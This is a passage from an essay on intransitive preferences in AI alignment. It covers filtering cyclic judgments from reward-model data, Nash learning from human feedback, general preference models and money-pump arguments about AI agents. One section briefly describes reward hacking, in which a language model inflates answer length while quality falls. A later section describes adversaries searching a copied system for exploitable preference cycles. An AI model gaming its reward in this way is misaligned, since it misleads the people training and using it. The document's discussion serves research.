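Other methods do search for cycles. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that judge other models' responses, and finds cycles in 5% to 9% of sets of four responses. Its method ranks the responses by wins minus losses, deletes the judgments that contradict this ranking, and calculates each response's reward from the remaining judgments. *ELSPR* (2025) describes a similar filter for the data used to train such judges, which keeps about 80% of it. Nasipuri and colleagues delete enough majority judgments to break every cycle but never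 delete a unanimous judgment.

There are good reasons to clean the data, since random mistakes and disagreement between annotators can both produce cyclic preferences that no annotator has. When language models act as judges, an error rate of 2% to 3% per comparison would be enough to explain the observed cycles. If a judge has a fixed ranking of four responses and gets one of the six comparisons wrong, the mistake creates a cycle unless the two responses are neighbours in the ranking. Three of the six possible mistakes therefore create a cycle.

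Any score must also fail to match at least one judgment in a cycle, and deleting a judgment can predict choices better than averaging. In the uneven example, the weakest judgment is that B is better than C. Deleting it leaves the order C, A, B, which agrees with two of the three majorities and predicts 67% of individual choices. Bradley-Terry training on all the data gives an order that agrees with only one majority and predicts 53%.

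But deleting a judgment also makes the reward model too confident. Without the comparisons of B and C, Bradley-Terry training fits the other two pairs exactly and gives C a 95% chance of beating B, even though 60% of annotators preferred B. Training on all the data also gets this pair wrong, but it gives C only a 63% chance.

The choice of which judgment to delete can also be arbitrary. In a cycle of three responses with one judgment per pair, every response has one win and one loss, so wins minus losses can't identify a mistake. Comparisons with other responses may break the tie, but only by showing which judgment fits worst with a single ranking, and someone with comparative values would expect some of their judgments to fit badly.

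The experiments also do not show that the deleted judgments were mistakes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained language models with several kinds of reward and compared them on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult prompts. Their method, which deletes judgments, scored 52.9, while rewards based on simple win rates scored 51.6. Fitting scores by least squares, which drops the cyclic part without deleting any judgments, scored 52.5. Scores varied by about one point between training runs, so deletion has no clear advantage over least squares.

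They also found that reversing the suspect judgments worked slightly worse than deleting them, which they take to confirm that cycles come from random errors. A judge with a stable cyclic preference could produce the same result, since reversing one of its judgments would also replace it with a false one. Their mathematical argument that judgments that appear in many cycles are probably errors assumes that there is a true ranking and that mistakes are independent. They could test this by asking the judge again and checking whether the same cycles return.

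The evidence from Skywork-Reward-V2 is stronger, but it concerns bad labels in general. When people checked a sample of the filter's decisions, they agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it flipped. Adding flipped labels to the training data raised one reward model's average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6. In an earlier experiment, adding 12 million uncleaned comparisons had produced almost no improvement. These results are a good reason to clean public data, much of which other language models had labelled. But we can't learn from them, or from benchmarks that designate one response to each prompt as the best, how often the filter flipped a label that was part of somebody's considered cycle.

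Such cycles would also be unlikely to reach the gold model. Annotators followed written guidelines for each comparison, prioritized objective and uncontroversial questions, and skipped pairs they couldn't decide. About a quarter of the comparisons were subjective, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues expect cycles to cluster among these. They acknowledge that their guidelines may miss minority preferences and that some discarded comparisons may be correct.

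They suggest other developers could use the same cleaned data to train models that represent intransitive preferences. But a model that can represent cycles, such as those used in Nash learning from human feedback, can only learn the cycles that cleaning leaves in the data. Developers who may want to train such a model should keep the original labels, with a record of who gave them, and clean a copy.

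## Nash learning from human feedback: optimising pairwise preferences directly

Developers who want to keep the cycles in their data can replace the scores with a pairwise preference function, trained to predict how likely a person is to prefer one response to another.

It is harder to decide what the language model should then say. When responses have scores, the model can be trained to give the highest-scoring one. In a cycle, every response loses to some other response, so there is no best response. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for the best probabilities with which to give each response. The mathematics comes from decision theorists who were studying people's choices decades before language models existed.

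### From regret to pairwise utility

The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately David Bell, proposed regret theory in the early 1980s. On this theory, someone choosing between two bets considers each way things could turn out and compares what the two bets would pay. Fishburn and LaValle (1987), in *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty*, give a general version. For simple bets, a person prefers f to g when

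Σ probability(s) × φ(f(s), g(s)) > 0

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world s, and φ(x, y) measures how much better it is to get x when the other bet would have paid y. If φ is just the difference between two utilities, this is ordinary expected utility. But if large differences count for more than their size, preferences can form a cycle. Suppose someone draws a ball that is equally likely to be red, green or blue:

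| Bet | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $30 | $20 | $10 |
| Y | $10 | $30 | $20 |
| Z | $20 | $10 | $30 |

X pays $20 more than Y on red and $10 less on both green and blue. If we square each difference, X beats Y by 400 to 200. Y beats Z and Z beats X in the same way, although all three bets offer the same prizes with the same chances. In *Nontransitive measurable utility for decision under uncertainty* (1989), Fishburn later derived this kind of rule from L. J. Savage's axioms for expected utility by weakening the axiom that preferences form an ordering and adding a dominance principle.

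The mathematician Peter Fishburn had already proposed a version for lotteries in 1982, called skew-symmetric bilinear utility. It compares lotteries p and q by averaging over every pair of outcomes they could produce:

φ(p, q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ φ(i, j)

The person prefers p to q when φ(p, q) is positive. "Skew-symmetric" means swapping the two options reverses the sign, so φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q). "Bilinear" means the function is linear in each lottery's probabilities. As *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) points out, the values of φ for pairs of sure outcomes therefore determine all its other values. The formula ignores which colour produces which prize, so it treats the three bets above as the same lottery. Preferences over sure outcomes can still form a cycle.

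Expected utility is the special case φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). Fishburn's theory keeps the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of completeness, since φ(p, q) is always positive, negative or zero, and continuity, but it does not require transitivity or independence. For example, independence fails if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin. Although A beats B, an even mixture of A and C loses to an even mixture of B and C, because A's loss to C and C's loss to B together outweigh A's win over B.

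Convexity is weaker than independence and can partly replace it. Convexity implies that if p is better than both q and r, p is also better than any mixture of q and r. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) derives Fishburn's form from continuity, convexity and a technical symmetry condition that lets one function measure the strength of a preference from either side.

### Why some lottery is always undefeated

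Suppose two players each choose a lottery, p and q, and the second player pays the first φ(p, q). John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that this game has a value v: the first player has a lottery that guarantees at least v, and the second has one that never pays out more than v. Skew-symmetry makes the players' positions identical, so neither can guarantee more than the other, and v must be 0. The first player therefore has a lottery p\* for which φ(p\*, q) is at least 0 whatever q is, which means that no lottery is preferred to p\*.

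Fishburn pointed this out in 1984. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) explains that it also follows from a more general result that Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1971 for continuous and convex preferences. When preferences form a cycle, every sure outcome loses to another, but there is a mixture of them that no outcome or other mixture beats. In rock-paper-scissors, that mixture gives each option a probability of one third.

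*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities* (Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues, 2016) brought Fishburn's functions into reinforcement learning to compare policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first treating learning from human feedback as a search for such an equilibrium.

### A game between two policies

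Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the idea to language models at Google DeepMind. They first train a preference model that reads a prompt and two responses and estimates how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer the first. They then look for a policy, here a language model's probabilities of giving each response, that solves

π\* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π beats π′) ]

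where P(π beats π′) is the average probability that a person prefers a response from π to one from π′. When both players use π\*, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. It wins at least half the time against any other policy.

In the uneven cycle described earlier, A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.7. Against a rival that always answers A, a policy's chance of winning is 0.2 above even when it answers C and 0.4 below even when it answers B, so it must answer C twice as often as B to break even. Against a rival that always answers B, its chance is 0.4 above even when it answers A and 0.1 below even when it answers C, so it must answer C four times as often as A. The equilibrium policy therefore answers A, B and C with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and it also breaks even against a rival that always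 answers C.

A system that maximises the fitted Bradley-Terry scores always answers A, the least likely answer in the equilibrium. A rival that always answered C would beat that system 70% of the time. A scores highest because it beats B by a large margin, but in the equilibrium that margin makes C more likely, because C beats A.

The fitted scores also depended on how often annotators compared each pair. A preference function with enough data avoids this problem, because the right output for A and C is 0.3 no matter how the developers sampled the pairs. Munos and colleagues add that the sampling can still matter if the data is limited or the network is imperfect.

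They also argue that mixing can suit a divided population. Suppose there are three types of people, each with one firm preference and otherwise indifferent. The first type prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of people, a reward maximiser always gives response 1, but if the shares change to 35%, 32.5% and 32.5%, it always gives response 2. The equilibrium barely changes, giving the three responses with probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32% in the first case, and 32.5%, 32.5% and 35% in the second.

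Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a score. A policy that trains against itself can cycle from A to C to B and back to A, because each response is the best reply to the one before. The average of all its past versions may converge, but storing many versions of a large language model takes a lot of memory. Munos and colleagues instead train the policy against a blend of its current and original versions and penalise it for moving away from the original. They prove that in a simplified setting the latest version converges to the equilibrium of this penalised game. In the uneven cycle, if the three responses start out equally likely and the penalty strength is 0.05, the equilibrium policy answers A 21% of the time, B 22% and C 57%. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also finds a possible stability problem in simple self-play and proposes another way to correct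 it.

In a text-summarisation test judged by the language model PaLM 2, the best version of the method beat a standard RLHF model 59.8% of the time. Plain self-play beat the RLHF model 48.9% of the time, and a model trained only to beat the original won 14.8%. The comparison provides little evidence about cycles. Munos and colleagues do not present it as evidence that their approach is superior, because the methods relied on different learned models of preference.

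### When the answer is mixed

Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, if no pair of responses is tied and there is no penalty, the equilibrium policy mixes responses exactly when no single response beats every other by a majority. If one response does beat every other, a policy that always gives it defeats any policy that sometimes gives a different one. Without such a response, any policy that always gives the same response loses to one that always gives a response that beats it. The mixture must include at least three responses, because a policy that always gave the stronger of two would defeat a mixture of both.

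They also estimate how often a majority winner exists when each annotator has a ranking drawn from the Luce model. As the number of responses n grows, this probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n with three annotators and nearly in proportion to 1/n with many. Like their result on cycles, this is about small groups of annotators. In a whole population that fits the Luce model, the response with the largest weight wins, so the equilibrium gives only that response.

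Mixing does not protect a minority when there is a majority winner, although Liu, Long and colleagues describe it as a way to preserve minority preferences. In the earlier example, three annotators rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The equilibrium policy always outputs A, which the two rank last, whereas Bradley-Terry training picks B, which all five rank first or second.

### Preference models that can hold a cycle

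A preference model that reads two responses together has to run once for every pair, or 4,950 times for 100 responses. Its output can also depend on which response comes first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a General Preference Model that reads each response once. In its simplest form, it gives response i two numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, and computes the log-odds that i beats j as

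s(i, j) = aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ

One can picture each response as an arrow from the centre of a clock face. Response i beats j if j's arrow is less than half a turn anticlockwise from i's, so three arrows spaced a third of a turn apart form a cycle. If b is the same for every response, s depends only on the difference between the a's, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Larger versions add the results from several such planes, using weights that depend on the prompt. With enough planes, they can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences.

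Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four sets of cycles that they built from ratings of honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction following. It predicted 100% of the comparisons, while Bradley-Terry models predicted 50% to 63%. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so this result confirms that the model can represent cycles, but it doesn't show that people's preferences are cyclic.

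On RewardBench, a test of whether a model picks the better of two responses, the General Preference Model scored 82.3% against 74.9% for Bradley-Terry with a small base model, and 91.9% against 90.6% with a larger one. Cycles are an unlikely explanation for these gains, because each test item asks about only one pair. When Zhang and colleagues used the models to train a language model, the results after three rounds were mixed:

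| Preference model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 2B | 44.2% | 42.2% | 2,151 |
| General Preference Model, 2B | 48.3% | 37.7% | 2,582 |
| Bradley-Terry, 8B | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1,969 |
| General Preference Model, 8B | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |

These are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo also judged the answers. The General Preference Model led to more wins but much longer answers, and it did worse after the adjustment for length. The training method also maximises average log-odds instead of average probability. In the uneven cycle, this would raise C's share of the unpenalised equilibrium from 57% to 64%.

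Huang and colleagues identify a weakness in the General Preference Model. Suppose a fourth response is better than all three responses in a cycle. On the clock face, it can only beat responses within half a turn of it, but the arrows of a cycle never fit within half a turn. Extra planes help, but for any fixed number of planes, there is some cycle for which no such winner can exist. Their hybrid reward-cyclic model keeps the transitive and cyclic parts of the preferences separate:

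s(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + cyclic(i, j)

A response with a large enough reward r can then beat every response in a cycle. On RewardBench 2, where a model chooses among four responses, the hybrid scored 57.6% with a small base model. The best General Preference Model scored 56.4%, and Bradley-Terry scored 55.9%. With a larger base model, the hybrid scored 70.95% and Bradley-Terry scored 70.10%.

Huang and colleagues also vary the weights of the two parts during training. In their main experiments, the transitive and cyclic parts have weights of 2 and 0 in the first round, and 1.58 and 0.42 by the third. With the small preference model, training on this schedule gave a win rate of 46.8% on the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard, against 42.1% for the General Preference Model and 40.9% for Bradley-Terry with ordinary self-play. The gain came from training that never gave the cyclic part its full weight.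 The "cyclic" part may also not be purely cyclic, because the mathematical separation requires its vectors to average to zero, and they did not.

In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) use the General Preference Model to make reward hacking harder. A language model trained on one score may improve whatever the score is most sensitive to, such as length, while everything else gets worse. Their method samples eight responses to a prompt and measures how well each does on average against the other seven in each of three planes. It rescales the results so that no plane dominates, then adds them up. If the differences between responses become concentrated in one plane, a monitor reduces that plane's weight and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the original model.

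The trained model won 56.5% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.9% for a model trained similarly with a Bradley-Terry reward, and its answers were shorter. With one plane instead of three, it won only 44.2%. A single plane can represent a cycle of three, so the improvement from using three planes is better evidence that keeping several dimensions of quality apart helps than that representing cycles does. The rescaling also changes how much each plane counts, so the training target is no longer the equilibrium of the learned preferences. Umer and colleagues used one starting model and one set of preference data, and an automated judge scored the results.

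### Are general preference models easier to exploit?

The freedom to represent any pattern has a cost. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, illustrate it with K responses and n human judgments of each pair. They assume that the true preferences are transitive, with P(i beats j) = ½ + rᵢ − rⱼ. One can estimate each pair's probability separately, or use all of a response's comparisons to estimate its reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in any pair is at most

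- √( log(K(K − 1)/δ) / 2n ) for the separate estimates;
- √( 2(K − 1) log(2K/δ) / nK² ) for the rewards.

The first bound is larger by a factor of order √K, because each reward pools K − 1 comparisons. With 100 responses, 100 judgments per pair and 95% confidence, the bounds are about 0.25 and 0.04. The difference matters because training tends to push a language model toward responses that the preference model overrates.

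These are upper limits on the errors, though, and the example assumes the structure that a reward model needs. If preferences are cyclic, a reward model has errors that more data can't remove. In the uneven cycle, for example, Bradley-Terry training gives A a 53% chance of beating C. The General Preference Model also shares information between pairs through its network, unlike a method that estimates each pair separately. The example gives good reason to expect general models to need more data, but how much more they need in practice is an open question.

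To remedy this, Formenti and colleagues search for comparisons that the preference model is likely to get wrong, so that people can label them. They train five preference models and then have two language models play a game against each other. The Leader writes a response, aiming for the five models to agree on how it compares with any alternative. The Follower reads that response and writes an alternative, aiming for the five models to disagree as much as possible on the comparison. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves after seeing the other's choice.

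After training, 33.7% of the pairs reached a level of disagreement that only 10% had reached before. A separate language model stood in for human judgment, and the share of pairs that both reached this level and reversed its verdict rose from 4.4% to 9.6%. But reversals fell overall, from 34.3% of pairs to 19.4%, so the benefit is that errors are easier to find. Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether labelling these pairs makes a preference model more reliable.

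### Does a lottery honour comparative values?

A pairwise preference function can represent pair-relative value without loss, but it can't represent menu-relative value, because it takes only two options as input and a third option can make some claims irrelevant. If the three pairwise preferences in Voorhoeve's medical example are equally strong, the equilibrium chooses each option a third of the time, whereas under Aggregate Relevant Claims, we should help the 10,000.

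The equilibrium does depend on the menu, but for a different reason. If only A and C are available in the uneven cycle, the equilibrium puts all its probability on C. Adding B raises A's probability from zero to 1/7, although preferences between A and C haven't changed. Someone with comparative values might accept this if B made some new consideration relevant, but here A's probability rises only because A beats B.

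Defenders can reply that the equilibrium handles the most troubling additions well. Suppose the developers add an exact copy of A. The two copies share A's probability of 1/7, and the probabilities of B and C don't change. If responses are scored by their average margins instead, the copy gives C a second rival that it beats, so C overtakes A. Social choice theorists call the undefeated mixture a maximal lottery, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) shows that, under some background conditions, choosing maximal lotteries is the only method that satisfies two requirements. One protects against additions like the copy of A, and the other says that if two groups would each choose the same lottery, the combined group should be able to choose it too. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) extends the first kind of protection to added responses that do no better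 than an existing one against any rival.

The method is also limited by being linear in probabilities. It values a policy by averaging comparisons between one response from that policy and one from a rival. Someone may also care about the policy as a whole, for instance that it gives two patients with the same symptoms the same advice, and no average of separate comparisons can express that. In *SSB utility theory*, Fishburn defends his approach on the grounds that it still allows a much wider range of attitudes to risk than expected utility does, while keeping the main results about stochastic dominance, the principle that a lottery is better if it gives higher chances of better outcomes.

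Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that Nash learning is "intrinsically more pessimistic" than reward training because it optimises against the worst possible opponent. They propose moving repeatedly from the current response to another, favouring responses that people prefer to the current one. They also prove that their method and Nash learning both stay close to reward training when the cyclic part of the preferences is small. Either method is therefore worth the extra trouble only if the cyclic part is large.

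The most serious objection is that the lottery is undefeated only until the system draws a response from it. In the uneven cycle, the system most often answers C, and 60% of people prefer B to C. Fishburn's approach treats this as unavoidable, since every response in a cycle loses to another. It requires only that no other lottery be better before the draw. That is a reasonable standard for a system whose rivals cannot see its answer before choosing their own.

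But a user who has read the answer can always offer the strongest alternative to it. People will prefer that alternative to A 70% of the time, to B 90% of the time and to C 60% of the time. If the system chooses its answers with the equilibrium's probabilities, the alternative wins 70% of the time overall, exactly as often as if the system always answered A. The system would do best against such a user by always answering C, which loses only 60% of the time.

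## Trading round a cycle: the money pump against an artificial agent

If an AI system has cyclic preferences, someone can always offer it an alternative that it prefers to what it has. If it also pays for each trade, it can end up where it started, but poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards. The AI safety writers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the argument to AI as a reason to expect advanced systems to act as though they had no cyclic preferences.

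Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with A, and a trader offers it three exchanges for a cent each:

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | C | 1 cent |
| Second | C | B | 2 cents |
| Third | B | A | 3 cents |

The agent prefers what it receives each time, so it accepts all three trades. It ends up with A again, three cents poorer, and the trader can start over. The agent can't easily avoid this loss by refusing to pay, because if it prefers C to A, it should be willing to give up some amount, however small, to have C instead.

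Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive around in circles, using up time and energy without improving its situation. Omohundro expects rivals to look for such weaknesses, which pushes companies and species to become more rational, but only where rivals already exploit their weaknesses. A self-improving AI would go further by examining its own design for every possible vulnerability and removing them all, as long as this did not take too many resources.

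Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) makes a similar argument with pizza. Someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for a pineapple one. They then accept two free swaps, first to onion and then back to mushroom. They could have kept both the original slice and the penny, so their strategy is dominated, which means that another available strategy is better in some respect they care about and worse in none.

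### An agent that sees the offers coming

In these examples, the agent treats each trade as though it were the last. Suppose instead that it knows the whole series in advance, and that refusing any trade ends the offers. It can then work backwards:

- At the third trade, it would have B and would pay another cent for A.
- At the second trade, accepting B would therefore mean ending up with A, three cents poorer. Refusing would mean keeping C, one cent poorer. It prefers C to A, so it would refuse.
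- At the first trade, accepting therefore means getting C for one cent, and refusing means keeping A. It accepts.

The agent pays one cent for something it prefers to A and then stops, so the pump fails. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson therefore considers the original version unconvincing in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). If the pump works only because the trader knows what is coming and the agent doesn't, the loss doesn't necessarily show that the agent is irrational.

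In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz presented a money pump that works even against a far-sighted agent. The trader repeats any offer that the agent refuses. Gustafsson describes a version with three offers in total.

The agent will accept the third offer, whatever it is, because nothing comes afterwards. Suppose it has taken C and is considering the second offer, which is B. If it accepts, it will then trade B for A and end up with A, three cents poorer. If it refuses, the trader will offer B again and the agent will accept, ending up with B, two cents poorer. It prefers A to B by more than a cent, so it accepts B at the second offer. If it had refused C at the start, it would take C at the second offer and B at the third. Its first decision is therefore between ending up with A, three cents poorer, and ending up with B, two cents poorer. It prefers the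 former, so it takes C and ends up with the A it started with, having paid three cents.

The weak point in this reasoning is that the agent has to trust that it would choose rationally even after making an irrational choice. Suppose it expects that, if it took C at the start, it would foolishly refuse B twice and be left with C. In that case, it would do better to refuse C at first and end up with B. The expected mistakes come only after a choice that would itself be a mistake, and it is hard to see why rationality should forbid an agent to expect them.

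Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed pumps that do not need the disputed assumption. In Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump, the agent has A, and accepting any offer ends the series:

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | It keeps A but pays a cent | It gets the second offer |
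| Second | It gets B | It gets the third offer |
| Third | It gets C | It keeps A for free |

At the third offer, the agent would take C, since it prefers C to A. At the second, its choice is therefore between B and C, and it would take B, which it prefers. At the first, its choice is between paying a cent to keep A and ending up with B. It prefers A even at that price, so it pays the cent. It could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

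The agent never has to predict what it would do after a mistake. If it could reach the third offer without making one, it would take C there, which would make its earlier refusal of B a mistake. So it can reach the third offer only by making a mistake. If it could reach the second offer without a mistake, it would therefore have to take B, which would make its earlier refusal to pay the cent a mistake. So it must pay at once. Gustafsson extends the series so that the agent pays more than $1,000,000 for A, provided that adding a penny to each of the options it is comparing doesn't change its preferences.

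A short-sighted agent escapes the Upfront Money Pump. It sees no point in paying for A when it already has A, refuses B because it prefers A, and then takes C for free. The original pump works only on short-sighted agents and the Upfront Money Pump only on far-sighted ones, so a trader using either must know how the agent reasons as well as what it prefers. The pump with repeated offers works on both kinds of agent.

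### Sticking to a plan

An agent could also decide at the start to refuse every offer and then do so, which philosophers call resolute choice. In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent then keeps A without paying, but at the third offer it must turn down C, which it prefers to A. Gustafsson rejects resolute choice on the principle that what is rational to choose depends only on the options still available. By the third offer, only A and C remain, so on this principle the agent should choose C.

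Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can money-pump a resolute agent, but argues that rationality applies to each action separately and so doesn't require resoluteness. He still doubts that being open to exploitation proves a preference irrational. On this view, philosophers would need a different argument to show that cyclic preferences are irrational.

To predict what an AI system will do, we need to know whether it will choose resolutely, not whether resolute choice is rational. A post titled *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that an agent could look at all the possible sequences of trades before it starts. But looking ahead isn't enough unless the agent also sticks to its plan. In the original pump, an agent might look at every plan and reasonably decide to make two trades and stop at B. Once it has B, though, it can no longer keep A for free, and it prefers A to B, so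 it pays for the third trade.

An agent with memory can also avoid the pump by never accepting anything it likes less than something it has already had. In the original pump, the agent trades A for C but then refuses B, because it likes B less than A. It does the same when the offers are repeated. In the Upfront Money Pump, it refuses the first two offers and takes C at the third. It never pays more than a cent, and it doesn't need to know the series of offers in advance.

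If the rule only forbade taking back something the agent had given up, the agent would trade A for C and C for B before stopping, having paid two cents to replace A with something it likes less. Even the better rule has a drawback, because the agent keeps C when it could have B, which it prefers. Another agent with the same preferences that had started with C would have taken B. Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how strongly the agent prefers B to C and how likely it is to meet a trader.

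### Which comparative values can a trader exploit?

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* defines a "local" preference for one pizza topping over another as a disposition to take the first when offered just those two. To build a money pump from local preferences, we need to assume that they still hold when other options are available. That assumption is true by definition if value is pair-relative, but not if it is menu-relative.

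Rabinowicz makes a similar distinction. A preference between two options reflects which is worth choosing when only those two are available, not which is worth choosing from a larger menu. A cycle is "benign" if the agent can still choose rationally from the whole set, and "vicious" if it can't. Voorhoeve's view about medical help, on which a claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with its strongest competitor, produces a benign cycle. Let A be saving one dying person, B be curing billions of people of a very slight impairment, and C be curing 10,000 people of a considerable one. On this view, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, but C is the right choice when all three are available.

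Rabinowicz thinks that the pump with repeated offers works even on agents whose cycles are benign, because backward induction reduces each decision to two results, one for accepting and one for refusing. Someone with menu-relative values should dispute this reduction. Under it, an agent facing the second offer in the Upfront Money Pump is choosing between B and C, because it predicts that it will not end up with A. But in the medical case, a hospital facing that offer could still save the dying person by refusing two more offers, and its prediction that it won't do so doesn't remove that person's claim. The claims of the billions therefore remain too weak to count, C beats B, and the hospital refuses B. It also refuses to pay for A at the start, and it gets C for free.

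The same hospital can avoid the other two pumps if it knows the series of offers. In the original pump, it takes C for a cent and stops. When the offers repeat, if it takes C immediately and then refuses B, its last decision will be between B and C with no way left to save the dying person, and it will choose B. If it waits and takes C at the third offer, it avoids that decision and still pays only a cent.

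But if the offers come as a surprise, and the hospital believes each is the only one it will get, it faces three menus of two options and goes all the way round the cycle. An agent with fixed transitive preferences can't lose this way, however surprising the offers are, because each trade takes it further up the same ranking. The hospital could protect itself by assuming that any option it gives up may come back. But if this assumption is wrong, it will refuse to help the billions because of a claim it can no longer satisfy.

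Pair-relative value that forms a cycle is therefore the kind of comparative value most exposed to money pumps. For example, someone who compares Tversky's gambles by a threshold rule ranks D and E the same way whether or not A is available, so knowing the whole series changes none of the comparisons. To avoid the pump, such an agent needs to commit to a plan or use a rule that depends on the past. Pair-relative value without a cycle isn't exposed to these pumps, although philosophers have designed others for agents with incomplete preferences.

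### Torture and dust specks

Yudkowsky has also used transitivity to argue about what is right. *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2007) asks which is better: that one person suffers fifty years of torture, or that 3^^^3 people each get a dust speck in one eye. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, each of them a 3, about 7.6 trillion levels high. Most people chose the dust specks. Yudkowsky's follow-up, "Circular Altruism", argues for the torture in steps:

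1. It is better for one person to suffer fifty years of torture than for a googol people (10¹⁰⁰) to suffer one second less.
2. It is better for a googol people to suffer that than for a googol times as many to suffer slightly less again.
3. One can repeat this until the choice is between two dust specks each for a huge number of people and one dust speck each for a googol times as many.
4. By transitivity, the torture at the start is better than the dust specks at the end.

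There is plenty of room for these steps, since fifty years is only about 1.6 billion seconds, while a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol) allows 10⁹⁸ multiplications by a googol, and 3^^^3 is much larger still. Someone who accepts every step but prefers the dust specks to the torture has cyclic preferences. Yudkowsky compares this to driving from San Jose to San Francisco to Oakland and back to San Jose, which may be fun but doesn't get you anywhere.

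This argument has the same form as Temkin's series of pains, but Temkin leaves open which claim to give up, and transitivity alone can't settle that. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* itself points out that the pizza argument doesn't determine which topping to prefer, because at least six orderings would stop you from paying to trade in a circle. Similarly, someone could keep the preference for dust specks and reject one of the steps, but they would then have to say that at some point a slightly milder pain is better however many more people suffer it, which also seems hard to believe.

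Yudkowsky therefore needs a reason to trust the steps more than the final comparison. One reason is that nobody can imagine 3^^^3 people, so our reaction to that number is probably unreliable, though the steps also involve numbers nobody can imagine. In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, Yudkowsky reports Paul Gowder's objection that both the preference for dust specks and utilitarianism depend on intuition.

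*How bad is the torture option?* calculates how many dust specks would be as bad as fifty years of torture. It supposes that people have ten perceptions a second, and that a moment of torture is 2¹⁹, or 524,288, times as bad as a dust speck. Fifty years of torture would then be about as bad as 8 quadrillion dust specks, which is far fewer than 3^^^3. The calculation also assumes that every harm has a place on one scale and that harms to different people add up. Someone who prefers the dust specks is likely to reject one or both of these assumptions.

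Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends Yudkowsky's conclusion in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*. A commenter on a forum copy of the post replies that dust specks in a trillion different eyes are isolated events and never combine into a large pain that anyone feels. This is true, but the same reasoning would apply to torture. The pains of a million tortured people don't combine in anyone's mind either, and they are surely worse than one person's.

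A better reply draws on Temkin's idea that how much the number of people matters can depend on which harms are being compared. On this view, every step is correct and so is the preference for dust specks. The reason for each step is that far more people would suffer almost as much, but that reason does not apply when the first outcome is compared with the last. Linking the steps assumes either that it does apply or that the verdicts carry over without it. Anyone who holds the essentially comparative view denies both, so the argument can't refute them.

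Yudkowsky could answer that a person with these preferences will still trade in circles. But if their values are menu-relative, they may choose the dust specks when there are only two options and something in the middle when the whole series is available. This reply doesn't show that the dust specks are the right choice, and it doesn't apply to someone whose preferences between pairs stay the same whatever else is on offer. Even that person would need about 1.6 billion trades to complete the circle by removing one second of torture at a time.

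### Who would exploit a powerful AI system?

Adam Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that a system gains nothing from being immune to exploitation that never happens. To pump a system, someone has to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them, and control the things it wants to trade for. That person may also have easier methods. People usually exploit each other through lies, threats, economic power or better information, and transitive preferences don't protect against any of these.

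Bales adds that successful organisations are often exploitable in theory. Company boards vote by majority, which can produce cycles even if every member has transitive preferences, but strong competition hasn't made them stop voting this way. Either people rarely exploit the cycles or voting has advantages that make up for it. The comparison is suggestive, but AI systems may be easier targets than boards. Bales mentions that an adversary could obtain a system's source code, and someone with a copy could test offers on it until they found a pump that worked.

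Losses can also occur without an exploiter, as in Omohundro's example of driving between cities. Rabinowicz discusses a lawn that people cross to save time. One more crossing never makes a visible difference, so crossing always seems better than walking around, but after enough crossings the lawn is ruined and everyone would prefer to have walked around it. An AI system that makes millions of small decisions could do similar damage. To prevent this, it only needs to avoid the cycles it is likely to meet. The argument for removing every cycle depends on there being adversaries who might search for any of them.

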